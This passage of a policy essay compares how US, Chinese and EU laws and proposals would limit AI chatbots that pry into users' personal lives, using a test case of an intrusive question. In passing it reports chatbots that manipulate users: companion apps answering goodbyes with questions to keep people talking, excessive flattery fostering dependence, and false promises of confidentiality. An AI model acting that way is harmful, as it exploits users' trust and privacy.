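Confining each memory to the topic it came up in is a reasonable compromise. A diagnosis would stay available in conversations about health but would not come up when the user is planning a dinner, which is close to what contextual integrity requires. This approach suits a general assistant, which people use for separate tasks, better than a companion app, where one conversation may run for years and cover many topics.

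Companies can also let users adjust how caring a chatbot sounds, as OpenAI has done with a warmth setting in ChatGPT. The evidence suggests that this alone would have little effect on disclosure. In Kirk's trial, a more relationship-seeking manner barely raised people's comfort in sharing personal thoughts. Questions seem to matter much more, judging by Zhan and colleagues' trial.

A setting that limits personal questions would therefore probably do more than a warmth setting. Most of the people who talked to Day, the chatbot with hidden goals, wanted some control of this kind. The setting should be easy to change during a conversation, because some of Cao's interviewees sometimes wanted questions and sometimes wanted only sympathy. But the default matters most. Li and colleagues suspect that participants who could edit freely changed so little partly because people tend to leave things as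 they find them.

### What the laws would do about one question

A good test case is a woman who asks a chatbot for help with an email to her manager and mentions that she has had a bad week. The chatbot asks, "Is it the depression again, or are you and your husband still fighting?" It can write a good email without her answer.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Closest provision | Would it stop the question? |
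|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Notice that the chatbot is not human | No |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed; main duties begin in July 2027 | Memory off by default for under-18s, and limits on using their data | No |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Regular reminders that the chatbot is not human | No |
| China's interim measures | In force since July 2026 | Ban on drawing out personal information | Yes, read literally, if the service offers continuing emotional interaction |
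| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force since 2018 | Data minimisation, and stricter conditions for health data | Arguably, for an assistant; doubtful for a companion |
| EU AI Act | Ban on manipulation in force since February 2025 | Ban on manipulation that causes significant harm | Rarely |

### California and the rest of the United States

SB 243 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025) requires companion services to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could think otherwise. At least every three hours, the services must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law doesn't limit what a chatbot may ask or what the company does with the answer.

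New York's law similarly requires a suicide protocol and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Those reminders may not make people more guarded, since experiments have had conflicting results on whether people confide more readily in what they believe is a human or a machine. A notice telling users that the company receives the conversation would address disclosure more directly.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a comparison of American and Chinese policy, Xin (2026) argues that New York and California leave people to manage their own relationships with chatbots and intervene only in extremes such as suicide. That description fits California's SB 243, but the state has since gone further for children with Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companion services to switch off memory and push notifications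 by default for users under 18, and generally lets only a parent change those settings. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, so some adults may benefit too.

The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, or discouraging the child from taking worries about health or safety to a suitable adult. These behaviours invite children to confide, so restricting them may well reduce disclosure, though the chatbot could still ask a 15-year-old about her parents' divorce.

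Adam's Law does more to limit what a company can do with what a child tells its chatbot. The company may not sell a child's personal information, and may use it only as needed to provide the service, keep users safe, or comply with the law. It may not use what the child says about herself to target advertising, although it may, for example, show her an advertisement for boots if she expressed an interest in them during that session. Children who suffer harm can sue over the default settings and the chatbot's behaviour, but only public prosecutors can enforce the limits on data.

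An earlier version of the bill would have protected children's chats more strongly by making deletion within 48 hours the default, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). The final law turns off memory for children but lets the company store their conversations. The company must keep the record of a conversation for at least three years if it indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, and the company has either notified a parent or knows that the child has died or been seriously hurt. That record could help a family or a court establish what happened, but it is also the one the child would least want leaked.

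Adam's Law seems to leave a six-month gap in the special duties towards minors that SB 243 created. It repeals those duties without giving the repeal its own start date. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the main replacements don't begin until 1 July 2027. Unless another measure fills the gap, companies will have no duty under either law during those months to give children the three-hour reminders or to take measures against sexually explicit images.

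Independent audits could test for prying, and Zhan and colleagues recommend audits of chatbot apps. Adam's Law requires audits by 2029, but they check compliance with its own rules. An auditor would have reason to count personal questions only if the company's risk assessment treated prying as meeting the demanding standard of a "highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights". Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including most makers of companion apps, are exempt until 2032. That exemption partly addresses the American Innovators Network's objection to legislators that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups.

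AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, came closest of any American bill to addressing questions like the one about the husband. It would have restricted companion chatbots for children, and Newsday reports that it covered systems that simulate a relationship by retaining personal information and "asking unprompted emotional questions". Because these questions helped define which products the bill covered, a company might have avoided the restrictions by making its chatbot stop asking them. The technology industry objected that the bill was too broad and would take away useful tools such as AI tutors.

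As introduced by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The ban would stop companions from questioning children, but adults would gain no protection and would have to disclose personal information to prove their age before using a companion.

### China

Article 8 of China's rules on human-like interactive services is the only provision here that directly addresses elicitation. It forbids providers from generating content that "induces or extracts" personal privacy or personal information, in the wording of Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The draft clause, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered only secret or sensitive information.

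Read literally, the ban would stop a companion from asking how someone's day was. Regulators can hardly intend that, because the same rules require providers to ask for users' ages and emergency contacts and to notice when somebody is in danger. The article doesn't distinguish needed from unneeded information, so its effect will depend on enforcement. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines for serious breaches run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to twice that if the breach harms someone's life or health. A large company could easily afford these fines, but regulators can also shut the service down.

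According to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 19 forbids providers to keep a user from leaving by continuing the interaction. That would plausibly cover the companion apps that answered a goodbye with another question. Article 10 forbids providers to make dependence or psychological control a goal of the service. Article 8 is more useful here because a model can learn to encourage dependence without anyone having that goal. It bars excessive flattery that induces emotional dependence and damages users' real relationships, whatever the provider intended.

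The rules also require providers to get a user's separate consent before they train a model on sensitive personal information from chats. If a company complies, it can't use people's most intimate conversations to train its model on which questions draw out disclosure, unless those users agree. The final version is considerably weaker than the draft, which required consent for all chat data. Neither version would stop a company from using simulated users to train a model to pry, since they have no personal information to protect.

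For older people, the final rules require clear warnings, guidance on healthy use, and prompt replies to requests for help. The draft would have banned services that simulate an older user's relatives, which might have ruled out a doll that acts like a grandchild. The final version applies that ban to minors instead and encourages companionship services for older people. If any user is in obvious danger of suicide or facing a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. As with CareCall, another person may therefore learn what a user confides in a Chinese AI companion.

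Work assistants and question-answering services fall outside the rules if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. That probably excludes the chatbot helping with the email, unless its sympathy counts as such interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) raised the same uncertainty about the draft rules, which might have covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also criticise the final definitions and want vulnerability to be judged partly by a person's mental state. The current categories depend on age, so a severely depressed man of 40 gets no special protection until he is in crisis.

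### The European Union

The GDPR's data minimisation rule covers adults and children, and applies to both assistants and companions. An email assistant that asks about a user's marriage is arguably collecting more than its purpose requires. The rule limits a companion much less, because its stated purpose is to listen. Health data require a further justification, such as explicit consent.

The AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that falsely promised confidentiality to get a confession might meet the first part of that test. Significant harm would be harder to show, because it may come years later through a leak. A sincere, sympathetic question would probably meet neither part. The Act also requires companion services to disclose that they aren't human, starting on 2 August 2026 according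 to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. As in New York, this disclosure doesn't tell people where their answers go.

### Confidentiality like a doctor's

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that conversations with AI should be protected like conversations with doctors and lawyers. Legal privilege generally lets a client stop a court from forcing disclosure of confidential conversations. This protection would be valuable to someone who has told a chatbot about an affair and is now getting divorced.

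Privilege alone would not discourage prying, because it restricts courts and opposing lawyers but not the company. The company could still train on the conversation or use it to choose advertisements. Privilege might even encourage prying, because a chatbot could then truthfully tell users that their conversation is privileged, and they might disclose more. A therapist's duty of confidentiality comes closer to what users need, because it binds the listener. Extending that duty to chatbot companies would restrict how they use what people tell them, but it would take a further rule to stop them from asking for more than the user's purpose requires.

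The main objection to privilege is safety. Therapists can break confidence when a life is in danger, and a chatbot company would need a similar exception, so something would have to monitor the conversation. Privilege could also conceal a company's misconduct. The families suing Character.AI, for example, need the chats to show what its chatbots told their children. Giving the privilege to the user, or to the family after the user's death, would solve most of that problem, provided the company could not invoke it to protect itself.

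### Limits on inference

In *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, Chesterman (2026) argues that rules on collecting data don't cover what a chatbot infers. It may infer from a user's tone and hesitations that she is lonely, even if she never said so. Chesterman proposes that regulators ask whether a system drew sensitive inferences, whether it needed them, and whether it used them to influence her.

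European law already provides part of a remedy. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so they do not apply to a model that detects sadness in typed words.

A strict limit on inference would conflict with safety rules. China requires providers to notice extreme emotions, and a chatbot can't refer a suicidal user to help without first inferring that they may be at risk. A strict limit would also make chatbots less useful, since a sympathetic reply depends on guessing how the user feels. Chesterman's test of necessity allows inference for both purposes. A company could infer distress to respond to it, but could not keep the inference to decide when to offer a subscription.

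Limiting what a model may infer about people could also lead it to ask them for more personal information. If a model may not infer that someone is depressed, it has to ask her or do without the information. Being asked may be better for her, because she can refuse to answer.
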